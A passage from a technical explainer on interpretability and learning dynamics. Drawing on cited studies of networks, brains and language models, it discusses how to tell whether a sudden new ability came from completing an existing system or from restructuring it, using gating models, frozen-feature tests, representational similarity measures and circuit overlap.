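The experiment has two limits. First, an attention map already records where the right tokens are in one particular prompt, so transferring it doesn't give the network the ability to find them in a new prompt. Second, some heads had spread their attention almost evenly before the jump, and the experiment doesn't show whether this did anything useful. If it didn't, the network built its new part from spare capacity, which is completion. If it did, the heads changed roles, which is restructuring. Ablating these heads in the earlier checkpoint would help decide between the two.

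Baherwani and colleagues also supplied the missing part during training. They trained a small transformer to turn 16 input bits (zeros and ones) into 16 output bits. Each output bit depended on whether three particular input bits contained an odd or even number of ones. Each sudden drop in the loss came when the network learned which three input bits mattered for one of the outputs. When the researchers biased its attention toward the correct bits, it learned the task smoothly and almost immediately, because the calculation was easy once it had the right bits.

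They found the same in a task where each cell in a row depended on its nearest neighbors in the previous row. With 512 cells per row, the network made no progress in 10,000 steps. When its attention was biased toward those neighbors, the network began to improve after about 100 steps, however long the row was.

Scoring each part separately can distinguish these cases. If every part improves gradually, multiplication may explain the jump in the full ability. If one part's score jumps, researchers still have to ask how the network acquired that part, since it may have restructured something smaller to do so.

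### An opened gate

A part can also be ready for use but have no effect on the output. In *Abrupt and Spontaneous Strategy Switches Emerge in Simple Regularised Neural Networks*, Löwe, Touzo and colleagues (2024) built a very small network with such a part and compared its behavior with that of people who suddenly discovered a better strategy.

Ninety-nine people sorted clouds of moving dots by pressing one of two keys, and were told after each trial whether they were right. At first, only the direction of motion determined the correct key. On the hardest trials, just 5 percent of the dots moved in a consistent direction, and people scored only about 60 percent. After 400 trials, the color of the dots also began to predict the correct key, but nobody told the participants.

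In a questionnaire near the end, 57 of the 99 said they had used color. Löwe and colleagues classed 49 people as sudden switchers because their accuracy on the hardest trials rose more steeply than that of anyone in a control group of 20, for whom color never became useful. Of the sudden switchers, 39 said they had used color. The other 18 people who reported using it had no comparably steep rise, so the same discovery did not always produce a visible jump in accuracy.

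The network receives one number for motion, x_m, and one for color, x_c. It multiplies each by a weight *w* and a gate *g*, adds some random noise η, and answers according to the sign of the result:

ŷ = sign(g_m w_m x_m + g_c w_c x_c + η)

The network learns by gradient descent, which changes each weight and gate slightly in the direction that reduces the error. L1 regularization adds a penalty proportional to the absolute size of the gates. It pushes each gate toward zero with the same force however small the gate already is. The researchers also added noise to every update. Without that noise, the updates for color are:

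change in w_c = α x_c g_c e

change in g_c = α (x_c w_c e − λ sign(g_c))

Here α is the learning rate, λ is the strength of the penalty, and *e* is the correct answer minus the network's output before it takes the sign.

While color is useless, the penalty keeps the color gate almost closed. The weight behind the gate has no penalty and hardly affects the output, so errors do little to correct it. Noise makes this weight drift away from zero, further in some networks than in others.

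Once color becomes useful, the error pushes the gate open and the penalty pushes it shut. In the experiment, λ was 0.07 and the color input was about 0.22 in size. If the error is 0.5 and the color weight is 1.2, the push to open the gate is 0.22 × 1.2 × 0.5, or about 0.13, which is stronger than the penalty. With a weight of 0.4, the push is only about 0.04, so the gate tends to stay shut. At the start of the color phase, the weight averaged 1.2 in networks that later switched suddenly and 0.4 in those that did not.

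The equations also show why a gradual learning rule can produce a sudden switch. As the gate opens, the weight grows faster because the gate multiplies its update. The larger weight then opens the gate faster.

Of the 99 networks, 46 switched suddenly by the same kind of criterion that the researchers used for people. On average, they switched 175 trials after color became useful, compared with 130 for people. Löwe and colleagues attribute the switches partly to "silent knowledge" in the color weights, which could not affect behavior while the gates were closed. The term is a little misleading for the period before color became useful, when a large color weight came from accumulated noise and contained no information about the task. But within five trials of color becoming useful, the networks that would later switch had a stronger learning signal for color, well before their answers improved.

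To test whether the weights helped cause the sudden switch, the researchers took 99 new networks, set their weights to the average values from the networks that had switched suddenly, and left the gates alone. The share of networks that switched suddenly rose from 46.5 to 70.7 percent, so the weights did help cause the switch but did not guarantee it. When the researchers removed the noise from the updates, no network switched suddenly.

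A more direct test of the gate would be to take a network just before its switch, set its color gate to the value it has at the end of training (about 0.7 on average), and change nothing else. If accuracy on the hardest trials rose immediately, that would show that everything behind the gate was already in place.

Löwe and colleagues conclude that behavior resembling insight can come from a system without complex mechanisms such as restructuring, but elsewhere they describe their aim as showing how "fast representational restructuring" can occur in simple networks. The model clearly supports the narrower claim that a sudden switch needs no special mechanism, since the same learning rule operates before, during and after it. Whether the switch involves restructuring depends on what happens to the old motion pathway.

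Around the time of the switch, the average motion gate was 0.5 both in networks that switched suddenly and in those that didn't. By the end of training, it had fallen to 0.2 in the networks that switched suddenly and stayed at 0.5 in the others. This is likely because motion does less to reduce the error once color produces the right answer, so there is less to counteract the penalty's pressure to close the motion gate.

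Deleting the color pathway at the end of training would therefore not bring back the earlier system. Suppose the motion signal was originally as strong as the noise in the output, which gives an accuracy of 84 percent. With the motion gate at 0.2 and the weight unchanged, accuracy on motion alone would be 66 percent. Motion still encodes the same property and pushes the decision in the same direction, but its pathway is weaker. Resetting the gate to 0.5 would restore its original strength.

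The switch is therefore completion, followed by the weakening of an older part. A researcher who only deleted the color pathway could mistake this for restructuring. To avoid this mistake, researchers can check, after deleting a new part, whether a simple change in the strength of the old parts restores their earlier performance.

The model can't show that restructuring is unnecessary in general, because it receives color and motion as two separate numbers and so already has the features it needs. Someone trying to solve the riddle about the man in the bar doesn't start with the idea of water as a remedy. People who switched strategies in the dot task may also have done so through a different process that produces similar curves.

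### A new readout on old features

A network may already have all the features it needs for a task and lack only a stage that uses them. A standard approximation, the linearized network, describes learning in which the features stay fixed:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

Here *f*(*x*; θ) is the network's output for an input *x*, θ is its parameters, and θ₀ is their starting values. The gradient ∇*f*(*x*; θ₀) lists how strongly a small change in each parameter would affect the output. The approximation is good as long as θ stays close enough to θ₀. Within that range, the network works like a linear readout that puts adjustable weights on fixed features, which are the entries of the gradient.

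The kernel of the network compares these features for two inputs:

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀) · ∇f(x′; θ₀)

The kernel measures how much a training step on *x*′ changes the output for *x*. If it is large, the step changes that output strongly, and if it is zero, the step has almost no effect. The kernel stays nearly fixed throughout training in lazy learning, but in rich learning it changes substantially, and so does the way the network generalizes from one input to another.

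A network with two parameters, *f*(*x*) = *abx*, shows the difference. Its kernel is (*a*² + *b*²)*xx*′. Suppose training has to raise the product *ab* by 1. If *a* and *b* both start at 10, they only need to reach about 10.05, and the kernel grows by 1 percent. If they both start at 0.1, they need to reach about 1.005, and the kernel becomes about 100 times larger. The output changes by the same amount in both cases, but the first is lazy learning and the second is rich learning.

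The network that Löwe and colleagues built multiplies a gate and a weight in the same way. When the color gate is closed, the color part of the kernel is proportional to the square of the color weight. It is therefore nine times as large in a network with a color weight of 1.2 as in one with a weight of 0.4, although both networks give the same answers.

Rich learning can happen without restructuring, because opening a gate changes the kernel even if every feature stays the same. A nearly fixed kernel is good evidence that a network kept its old features, but a changed kernel may only mean that one of them became stronger. So even if grokking is a move from lazy to rich learning, as some researchers describe it, it may or may not be restructuring.

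The frozen-feature test directly checks whether the old features are good enough. The researcher takes a checkpoint from before the jump, locks the layers that produce the features, and trains only a new readout. If the ability appears on examples outside the training set, the old features were sufficient. Because the features cannot change, the kernel of a linear readout stays fixed.

*Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?* (Raghu, Raghu and colleagues, 2019) applied this test to MAML, a method that prepares networks to learn new tasks from very few examples. MAML's outer training loop adjusts a network's starting parameters across many tasks, and its inner loop adapts the network to one new task in a few steps. The paper examined whether the inner loop builds new features or reuses those the outer loop has already produced.

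Their network had four layers that processed images and a final layer that chose among five classes. For each new task, it received one or five labeled images per class. The researchers locked more and more of the image-processing layers during the inner loop and measured accuracy on other images from the same classes. Random guessing would give 20 percent accuracy.

| Layers locked | Accuracy with one image per class | Accuracy with five images per class |
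|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 63.1% |
| First | 46.5% | 63.0% |
| First two | 46.4% | 62.6% |
| First three | 46.3% | 61.2% |
| All four | 46.3% | 61.0% |

Locking all four layers lowered accuracy by less than 1 point with one image per class and by about 2 points with five. So the old features were almost sufficient, although adapting them helped slightly with more examples. The image-processing layers also changed very little when the inner loop could adapt them. Raghu and colleagues then trained new networks in which, from the beginning, the inner loop could change only the final layer. These networks performed about as well as the originals. After training, the team could even remove the final layer and classify images by how similar their features were.

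This is strong evidence that the inner loop mostly completes an ability. We can infer little from it about the outer loop, which had spent thousands of steps building features for this purpose and may have restructured them many times. The new tasks also used images from the same collection as the training tasks. *Meta-ticket* (2022) reports that BOIL, a method that adapts the earlier layers instead of the final one, outperformed MAML on tasks from other datasets. Reusing old features may therefore work best when a new task resembles the old ones.

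### Old and new activity patterns in the brain

Neuroscientists can study a related question with brain-computer interfaces. A computer records activity in an animal's motor cortex, a part of the brain that controls movement, and converts it into cursor movement with a formula that the experimenters wrote. They therefore know exactly which activity produces which movement, whereas without the interface they would have to infer this.

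The activity of neurons in a circuit is highly correlated, and *Neural manifold under plasticity in a goal driven learning behaviour* explains that a small number of patterns often accounts for most of it. One series of 48 experiments tested whether monkeys stay within these patterns when they learn. Three rhesus macaques first moved a cursor using a formula that suited their usual neural activity. The experimenters then changed the formula so that the same activity moved the cursor differently. The monkeys' performance dropped sharply and partly recovered over several hundred trials.

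After one or two hours of learning, the monkeys produced almost the same set of patterns as before, but used them for different movements. For example, a monkey might now move the cursor up with a pattern it had previously used to move it left. This strategy is called reassociation. The monkeys could instead have recovered by producing new patterns that worked especially well with the new formula, or by making some old patterns stronger and others weaker, but the recordings fit neither possibility. Reassociation also explains why the monkeys did not fully recover, since the old set contained no patterns that would have given them better control.

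In reassociation, as in the frozen-feature test, the patterns stay fixed. However, the experimenters, not the monkeys, changed the readout. The monkeys learned which existing pattern to produce for each intended movement, so the new part comes before the patterns.

Reassociation counts as completion if the old associations remain available beside the new ones, and as restructuring if the new ones replace them. Losey, Hennig and colleagues (2024) found an intermediate case in monkeys that returned to a familiar formula after learning a new one. The monkeys could still perform well with the familiar formula, but their neural activity did not return exactly to its earlier pattern and had become more suitable for the new formula.

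Longer training can produce new activity patterns. In a study led by Emily Oby, researchers chose a formula that required patterns the monkeys did not have. The monkeys needed about a week of practice and some coaching to learn to control the cursor, according to the University of Pittsburgh news release *Pitt and CMU Researchers Discover How the Brain Changes*. By then, new patterns had appeared. Because the experimenters had written the formula, they knew that these patterns made the skill possible.

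A frozen-feature test would have failed here because the old patterns alone couldn't produce the skill. But this doesn't prove that the brain restructured its activity. To find out, researchers would have to check whether the old patterns still appeared and still served the same movements.

The speed of learning is not a safe guide to what changed, in brains or in networks. These studies might suggest that fast learning reuses what the brain already has and slow learning changes the circuit. One theory of the fast learning says that the motor cortex stays the same and that animals change only the commands they send to it. But *Functional reorganization of motor cortex connectivity during learning* (Daie, Aitken and colleagues, 2026) reports changes in the connections within the motor cortex of mice that had learned an interface task in minutes. Their task differed from the monkeys' in that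 the mice had to change the activity of a single chosen neuron to earn rewards.

### How a frozen-feature test can mislead

A frozen-feature test can succeed even if the features lack the necessary information, because the readout can learn it during the test. For example, the imagined recoded network first encoded numbers as arbitrary labels. Suppose a researcher freezes these labels and trains a readout that assigns one adjustable value to each label and picks the number with the higher value. With enough training pairs, the values settle into the right order, and the readout can answer pairs it has never seen. The readout learned this order during training, so its success would not show that the old features were sufficient.

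The researcher can detect this by leaving some numbers out of the readout's training entirely. If both numbers in a test pair are new, the readout will perform at chance, because their labels contain no information about size. If the features had encoded numbers by size, as in the disconnected network, the readout could have placed the new numbers correctly.

More powerful readouts make this problem worse. If the features preserve enough detail to reconstruct the input, a readout with many layers can learn the whole ability from scratch, so its success would show only that the input was still recoverable. A useful control is to train the same readout on the features of a network with random weights. Random features can be surprisingly useful. Raghu and colleagues found that the features from one common training method worked even worse than random features.

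A readout that is too weak can cause the opposite error. Suppose a network encodes two properties, *a* and *b*, as +1 or −1, and the task is to decide whether they are the same. The product *ab* is +1 if they match and −1 if they don't. But a linear readout can only use a weighted sum of *a* and *b*, so it gets at most three of the four combinations right. A researcher might conclude that the network lacked a feature, when it only lacked a stage that could multiply the two properties.

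The readout should therefore be about as powerful as the stage the network gained. If that stage is unknown, the researcher can try several readouts, from simple to complex, and compare each with the control. The case for completion is strongest if a simple readout succeeds on the old features, fails on random ones, and handles inputs absent from its training.

Even if the old features were sufficient, the network may have gained the ability because training replaced them during the jump. To rule this out, a researcher has to compare the features before and after the jump.

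## Changes in the geometry of features

To compare a network's features before and after a jump, a researcher runs the same set of inputs through a checkpoint from each side of the jump and records the activity at the same layer. This gives two tables, X for the earlier checkpoint and Y for the later one, each with one row per input and one column per neuron. The inputs are the same, so any difference between the tables comes from training.

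The set should include inputs that the earlier system could handle. In the imagined disconnected network, for example, a set of only number pairs would not show whether the part that compares word lengths kept its features.

Subtracting one table of neuron activity from the other reveals little, because the same arrangement of points can reappear rotated, with every neuron's activity changed. Researchers therefore use measures that certain changes, such as rotation, do not affect.

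### Measures of similarity and dimension

The distance matrix lists how far apart the representations of each pair of inputs are:

Dᵢⱼ = ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖

A distance matrix stays the same if the whole arrangement of points shifts, rotates or flips. Researchers often compare two distance matrices by correlating their entries, which also ignores a uniform change in scale.

Kornblith and colleagues brought a related measure, centered kernel alignment (CKA), to neural networks in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019). They first measured how similar each pair of inputs was within each representation, then compared the two sets of similarities. *The Geometry of Updates* (2026) gives the formula for the linear version, which applies after subtracting the mean of each column:

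CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

Here ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1, and *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) describes it as the cosine of the angle between the two centered tables of similarities. These tables are the "kernels" in the name. They compare activations, whereas the kernel of a linearized network compares the effects of training steps. Linear CKA stays the same when the activations are shifted, rotated, reflected or uniformly rescaled, but it can change when a single feature grows or shrinks.

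The Procrustes distance is the mismatch that remains after rotating and flipping one arrangement to fit the other as well as possible:

d(X, Y)² = min ‖X − YQ‖² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2‖XᵀY‖∗

The minimum is over all rotations and reflections Q, and ‖·‖∗ is the sum of a matrix's singular values, which describe how strongly it stretches space along its main directions. If one table has fewer columns, the researcher adds columns of zeros to match the other. Rotating or reflecting a table doesn't change the distance, and neither does shifting it if the tables are centered first. Changing a table's overall size does change the distance, unless the researcher first scales both tables to the same size.

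The effective dimension describes a single representation. A common version, the participation ratio, uses the variances λ₁, λ₂ and so on along the principal components, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the activity varies along them:

PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

The ratio is 3 if three directions share the variance equally, and close to 1 if one direction has almost all of it. It does not depend on what varies along each direction, so a network could replace all its features and keep the same effective dimension.

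### A four-item example

Suppose a network represents four items with a one-hot code, so the first item is (1, 0, 0, 0), the second is (0, 1, 0, 0), and so on.

Change A appends a fifth coordinate, which is +1.5 for the first two items and −1.5 for the last two. Change B recodes the items as the points (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1) on the unit circle. In terms of features, A is completion because deleting the fifth coordinate restores the old code, while B is restructuring because no deletion can restore it.

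| Measure | Old code | After A | After B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distances between items | 1.41 | 1.41 or 3.32 | 1.41 or 2 |
| Linear CKA with the old code | 1 | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| Procrustes distance from the old code | 0 | 2.16 | 1.16 |
| Participation ratio | 3 | 1.41 | 2 |

Every row ranks the pure addition as the larger change. The calculation of CKA shows why. After centering, the one-hot items vary equally in three directions, with a sum of squares of 1 in each. Change A raises one of these sums to 10 and leaves the others at 1, while B produces sums of 2, 2 and 0. Because the old code weights its three directions equally, the formula simplifies to:

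A: (10 + 1 + 1) / (√3 × √(100 + 1 + 1)) ≈ 0.69

B: (2 + 2 + 0) / (√3 × √(4 + 4 + 0)) ≈ 0.82

The new coordinate in A dominates the variance. If it were even larger, CKA would fall toward 0.58, although the old code would remain intact. More generally, redundant features, duplicated features and unequal scaling can all lower the raw score (*Contravariance Theory*, 2026).

When the tables are scaled to the same size, the Procrustes distance ranks the changes correctly, at 0.53 for A and 0.61 for B. But the ranking depends on the size of the new coordinate. Doubling it to ±3 raises the distance for A to 0.71 and reverses the order again.

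A better test is whether a linear formula can recover one code from the other. After A, ignoring the fifth coordinate recovers the old code exactly. After B, the best linear formula recovers only two thirds of the old code's variance. It cannot separate the first and third items from the second and fourth, because the items in each pair are opposite each other on the circle and both pairs therefore have the same average position.

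A linear formula can predict both new codes perfectly from the old one, because the old code is one-hot and so lets the formula assign any values to each item. Predicting the new code from the old therefore cannot distinguish A from B, but recovering the old code from the new one can.

Braun and colleagues found a similar asymmetry when they predicted the hidden activity of one linear network from that of another. Predictions were worst when the source had a low-dimensional code and the target had a richer code that also carried details irrelevant to the task.

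Their result also suggests that a network may lose part of its old code because it stopped encoding details that no later stage used. Failure to recover the old features is therefore better evidence of restructuring if the earlier network used them.

The researcher also needs to test the formula on inputs that were not used to fit it. A layer often has more neurons than the researcher has inputs, and a linear formula can then fit almost any code perfectly. The test also covers only linear recovery. A nonlinear readout could still identify every item in B, because its four points are all different.

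Successful recovery shows that the old information survives, but that information may have moved to directions the old readout does not use. A stricter test is to apply the old readout to the new activity without retraining the readout.

### Representations that change within a prompt

A language model's representations can also change as it processes more text, even though its weights stay the same. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, studied this with a task called graph tracing. They placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple" and "bird", on a four-by-four grid and generated a random walk between neighboring words. They gave the model, Llama-3.1-8B, only the resulting sequence of words, and it had to predict a valid next step.

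At each context length, they averaged the activity for each word over the last 50 tokens and plotted the averages along the first two principal components. As the walk grew longer, the averages for the 16 words moved into a grid like the one that had generated the text. In another experiment, "apple" and "orange" were close together in an early layer but almost opposite each other in a later one, as they were on the prompt's ring.

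Park and colleagues tracked the change with the Dirichlet energy:

E = Σᵢⱼ Aᵢⱼ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²

Here *h*ᵢ is the average representation of word *i*, and *A*ᵢⱼ is 1 if words *i* and *j* are neighbors in the graph and 0 otherwise. The energy is low when neighbors have similar representations. It measures the fit to one graph and ignores distances between words that aren't neighbors. It would also be zero if all the words had the same representation. To rule this out, the researchers also standardized the representations and got similar but noisier results.

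The energy reached its minimum shortly before accuracy began to rise rapidly. Accuracy improved slowly at first and then much faster, and the turning point came later on larger grids. Park and colleagues call the change in representations a sudden reorganization, but the sharp turning point they measured was in accuracy, and they also write that the model develops the representation continuously.

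The researchers then used words that already had a geometry. Language models tend to represent the days of the week in a circle, so the researchers shuffled the days into a new ring and gave the model pairs of neighbors from it. The usual order of the week stayed in the first two principal components, and the new ring appeared in the third and fourth, where its energy fell. The old structure therefore remained the main source of variance.

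The model's predictions did change as it saw more examples. At first they followed the normal order of the week, but this tendency faded and they came to follow the new ring.

For the days of the week, the evidence favors a new structure added to the old one. The abstract of *Structured In-Context Task Representations*, which covers similar experiments, also reports that the new representation forms in different dimensions from those that encode the prior meaning. But the old circle may have kept its shape and lost its influence on the answer, which would be a change of role.

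Deleting the prompt always restores the earlier system, because the weights never changed. A useful deletion test would instead remove the third and fourth components in the middle of a long prompt. If the model went back to predicting the normal order of the week, the new ring would count as an addition.

The case of the unrelated words is less clear because the grid dominates the first two components, but the old meanings may remain in the others. The recovery test could settle this. For example, a researcher could train a readout on ordinary text to tell fruits from other things, then apply it to the words late in the walk.

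Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (*Belief or Circuitry?*, 2026) found that a model can represent two new structures at once. They mixed walks on a grid of 16 words with walks on a ring of the same words. When the two kinds of walk were equally common, the model's activity contained both shapes, in perpendicular sets of directions.

### Whether the new geometry produces the predictions

A model could also solve graph tracing without a map of the graph, because an induction head copies a node that followed the current one earlier in the walk, and that node is always a valid next step. Arditi argues in a 2026 blog post, *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, that these heads account for most of the model's performance and that the grid is a byproduct.

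Arditi removed the 32 strongest induction heads from the same model. Accuracy fell from about 90 to 40 percent, but the grid remained visible. Removing the 32 strongest previous-token heads, which pass information from each token to the next, lowered accuracy to about 30 percent and disrupted the grid. Removing 32 random heads left accuracy at about 85 percent.

To explain where the grid comes from, Arditi gave each word a random vector and added the average of its neighbors' vectors:

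new vector of word *i* = old vector of word *i* + average of its neighbors' old vectors

This single step produced a clear grid in the first two principal components. Previous-token heads could do something similar, because the word before "apple" in a random walk is always one of its neighbors.

If this account is right, the grid is mostly added to the old representations, with each word keeping its old vector and gaining something from its neighbors. In Arditi's simple model, a linear formula could recover 14 of the 15 independent differences among the 16 old vectors. The missing one is roughly the contrast between words on the black squares and words on the white squares if the grid is colored like a chessboard. The model is much simpler than a real transformer, and Arditi notes that it doesn't explain why the grid emerges late even though previous-token heads are active from the start.

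The grid does seem to affect the predictions somewhat. Jack Ransome removed three directions that carried most of the grid, and accuracy fell from 89.4 to 69.5 percent (*In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, 2026). Removing three random directions had no effect. Park and colleagues had earlier shifted one word's activity along the first two components to another word's position. The model's top prediction was then a neighbor of that other word 57 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent without the shift.

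Kowalyshyn and colleagues added the average difference between grid activity and ring activity to the model's activity on ring prompts. This produced about 45 percent of the difference in predictions between the two kinds of prompt. When they replaced late-layer activity on ring prompts with activity from grid prompts, the model favored steps that the ring prompt had never contained. They conclude that the model uses both copying and a representation of the graph.

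These experiments suggest that the grid is neither a mere byproduct nor the whole mechanism. None of them shows that the grid replaced the words' old features.

### A fall in dimension before an ability appears

In the study that compared accuracy with log-probability, Billa also examined whether the effective dimension changes before a model learns a task. The six transformers had between 405,000 and 151 million parameters. Each learned eight tasks at once: copying, reversing, comparing numbers, finding the parity of bits, sorting, addition, modular arithmetic and multiplication. Each task had three levels of difficulty.

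Billa measured dimension with RankMe, which uses the singular values σᵢ of the table of activations:

RankMe = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ), where pᵢ = σᵢ / (σ₁ + σ₂ + …)

Like the participation ratio, RankMe is 3 when three directions are equally strong, but it gives more weight to weak directions. In the four-item example, the RankMe of the centered codes is 3 at the start, 2.55 after A and 2 after B, so B is the larger change by this measure.

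Within the first 200 to 1,000 training steps, RankMe fell sharply for every task in every model and then recovered. In modular arithmetic, the lowest value was about 2 at every model size. Billa suggests that this is the smallest dimension the task needs, since remainders fit around a circle. In multiplication, the lowest value rose with model size. The fall was largest in the layers closest to the output.

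Billa counted a task as learned once accuracy reached 50 percent and stayed there for three checkpoints in a row, and counted the fall as a precursor if its lowest point came before the task was learned.

| Tasks | When models learned the middle level | Precursor |
|---|---|---|
| Addition, modular arithmetic, multiplication | After 2,600 to 6,900 steps | In all 18 combinations of task and model size |
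| Copying, reversing, comparing, parity, sorting | Mostly within 1,100 steps | Often none, because learning happened during the fall |

The result for hard tasks held in two more sets of training runs with different random starting values. In another of Billa's tables, which appears to include all three levels of difficulty, the precursor rate is 89 percent at two of the larger sizes and 100 percent at the three smaller ones.

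These rates are less impressive than they look because the fall happens near the start of training, at about the same time for every task. It will therefore come before a model learns almost any task that takes a few thousand steps. It even occurred for multiplication in the smallest model, which never learned the hardest level. Billa also found that the lowest value of RankMe did not predict which of the hard tasks a model would learn first.

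Results from larger models follow the same pattern. Billa examined three Pythia models, with 160 million, 410 million and 2.8 billion parameters. Seven easy benchmarks showed the early fall but no precursor. On a harder test of logical deduction, the largest model scored 0 percent through step 10,000, 24 percent at step 50,000 and 50 percent at step 143,000. RankMe had reached its lowest point at step 32 and recovered by step 1,000. Billa puts the gap between the recovery and the new ability at about 49,000 steps, which makes it hard to connect the two, especially with only one task of this kind.

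Billa tested whether the early change matters for later learning by freezing one layer of the smallest model for the first 1,000 steps. With one random start, freezing the output layer made the model learn the hardest addition problems 14,000 steps later, while freezing the input layer made it learn them 8,000 steps earlier. With a different random start, freezing either layer delayed learning addition. Billa concludes that the experiment gives no reliable evidence about causes.

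Just before the small models learned a task, linear classifiers, called probes, could often predict the right output from activity in the final layer. In modular arithmetic, the probes were right about 80 percent of the time, while the models were right slightly less than half the time. Part of this gap is an artifact, because the probes predicted one character at a time and the models had to get the whole answer right. Some probes can also do well on an untrained network.

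A fall in dimension fits both completion and restructuring, as the four-item example shows. Since this fall begins so soon after the random starting point, the network has hardly any earlier system to restructure. A better test would take one checkpoint after the recovery and another after the model has learned the task, then try to reconstruct the features of the first from the second.

### When geometry and function come apart

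The work of Braun and colleagues raises a more basic objection to all of these measures. Geometry can change while the answers stay the same, as their picture of two elephants showed. They also compared networks that computed different functions and found that how well one network's activity predicted another's depended mainly on the type of solution and much less on whether the functions matched.

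Braun and colleagues trained a linear readout on a network's hidden activity at one set of weights that reached the lowest possible error on the training data. They then moved at random through other sets of weights that reached the same error and gave the same answers, and the readout soon stopped working. So even the strict test, which reuses an old readout, can detect a change that doesn't affect the network's answers.

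Their own analysis offers a partial reply, because some solutions are much more robust than others. If small random errors affect the weights, and the errors in each layer are suitably scaled, the expected loss is:

L = (‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖² + c) / 2P

Each column of X is an input, so W₁X is the hidden activity. W₂ contains the readout weights, P is the number of training examples and *c* does not depend on the solution. Errors in the readout weights do more damage when the hidden activity is large, and errors in the first layer do more damage when the readout weights are large. The most robust solutions keep both small. Their hidden representations differ only by rotations, so they all have the same similarities between inputs, which the task determines.

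If training favors robust weights, a change in geometry is more likely to reflect a change in what the network computes. Low error on new examples and robustness to input noise do not give the same assurance. Braun and colleagues therefore warn against assuming, without a specific reason, that geometry and function match.

A researcher can also measure how much the geometry changes during stretches of training without a jump. If it changes as much in those stretches, the change at the jump is weak evidence about the ability.

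Performance can also improve while the measured geometry stays the same. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) gave models a sequence of words tracing a walk on a grid, followed by examples of a rule such as "move two steps down". The models represented the grid but often failed to apply the rule. They reached about 40 percent accuracy on a small grid and did worse on a larger one. When the prompt listed the words' coordinates, some models scored above 75 percent on the small grid, so learning the rule wasn't the main difficulty.

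Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026), in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, added complete demonstrations before the question in a similar task. Each demonstration included a walk on a graph of the same shape with the words in different places. The demonstrations raised accuracy in three models and on five kinds of graph, but they hardly changed the Dirichlet energy of the final walk or the accuracy of probes trained to identify neighboring words.

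Instead, the representation had moved. Probes trained on prompts with demonstrations failed on prompts without them, although the words kept similar positions relative to one another. A distance matrix would not show this move, because it does not record where the arrangement lies in the activity space. Erasing the graph information also hurt the predictions more when the prompt contained demonstrations, which suggests that the model was using that information more.

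This looks more like a better connection to an existing feature than a new feature. But the words in the examples of the rule did become better aligned with the graph, and a researcher who measured only the words in the walk would have missed that change. Matsutani and colleagues add that shortcuts, such as ruling out words that could not be the answer, explain part of the improvement.

### Features that dominate the variance

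CKA and the participation ratio give the most weight to whatever varies most in a representation, which may matter little for the network's task. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), Lampinen and colleagues trained networks to compute both an easy feature and a more complex one. The easy feature accounted for more of the variance in the networks' representations.

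This might have happened because networks usually learn easy features first. To test this, the researchers trained some networks on the hard feature until they had mastered it before introducing the easy one. The gap narrowed, but the easy feature still dominated.

An important addition can therefore barely change an overall score. Suppose an old feature has a variance of 100 and a new, unrelated feature has a variance of 1. Adding the new feature lowers linear CKA only from 1 to 0.99995 and raises the participation ratio from 1 to 1.02. Yet a later layer could multiply the new feature by a large weight, so that its output depends entirely on that feature. CKA almost misses this addition because its variance is small, whereas it exaggerated the addition in the four-item example because that variance was large.

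One remedy is a measure that ignores the size of individual features. Canonical correlation analysis finds the weighted sums of two sets of activity that correlate most strongly, and its result stays the same after any reversible linear change to either set. This means it can give faint noise as much weight as a strong feature. It also needs many more inputs than neurons.

Testing features one at a time is usually a better way to classify a jump. The researcher lists the features that the earlier system used, checks whether a linear readout can still recover each one after the jump, and compares the results with those from a stretch of training without a jump. A feature's size matters much less in this test, as long as the readout can distinguish the feature from noise. But even if all the old features survive, the components that use them may now serve different functions.

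## Reuse, change of role and replacement of circuits

To find out whether a jump restructured a circuit, a researcher has to trace what happened to each component of the earlier circuit. Each has four possible outcomes.

| Fate | The component's job after the jump | Effect of ablating it after the jump | What this suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | The same as before | The ability suffers about as much as before | Completion |
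| Joined by newcomers | The same, but new components share it | The ability suffers less than before | Completion |
| Changed role | A different job in the same circuit | The ability still suffers | Restructuring |
| Retired | None in this circuit | The ability hardly suffers | Restructuring |

A component that no longer performs its old function suggests restructuring, because deleting the newer components would not restore that function. An exception is a component that only became weaker, like the motion pathway in the dot-sorting network, because strengthening it would restore its function.

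Researchers need both ablation and observation to tell whether a component kept its role, changed roles or dropped out of the circuit. Ablation cannot distinguish a component that kept its role from one that changed roles, because the circuit depends on the component in either case. Observing what the component does, such as which tokens an attention head attends to, can show that its behavior changed, but not whether the circuit still uses it.

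### Measuring the overlap between circuits

Researchers often summarize such changes with the Jaccard overlap. It is the number of components that two circuits share, divided by the number that appear in at least one of them:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The overlap is 1 if the circuits have the same components and 0 if they share none. If an early circuit has one head and the later circuit has that head and two more, the overlap is 1/3. If the early circuit has heads 1 and 2 and the later circuit has heads 2 and 3, the overlap is also 1/3, although the circuit only grew in the first case and replaced half of its heads in the second.

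These cases differ in the share of early components that survive, which is 100 percent for the circuit that grew and 50 percent for the one that swapped components. This share is also more relevant to restructuring, because the presence of new components alone is consistent with completion.

### Turnover in induction circuits

Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, measured the overlap for induction heads in three language models that each use about a billion parameters per token. Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B use all their parameters for every token, while OLMoE, a mixture of experts, sends each token through only some of its 7 billion parameters. The abstract lists ten checkpoints per model, but the limitations section lists eight for OLMoE.

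At each checkpoint, Xu ran the model on 2,000 sequences of random tokens. Each sequence contained a pair A B and later a second A, where an induction head should attend to B. For every head, Xu divided the attention on B by a baseline for other positions. A head passed the screen if this ratio, called its selectivity, was at least 50.

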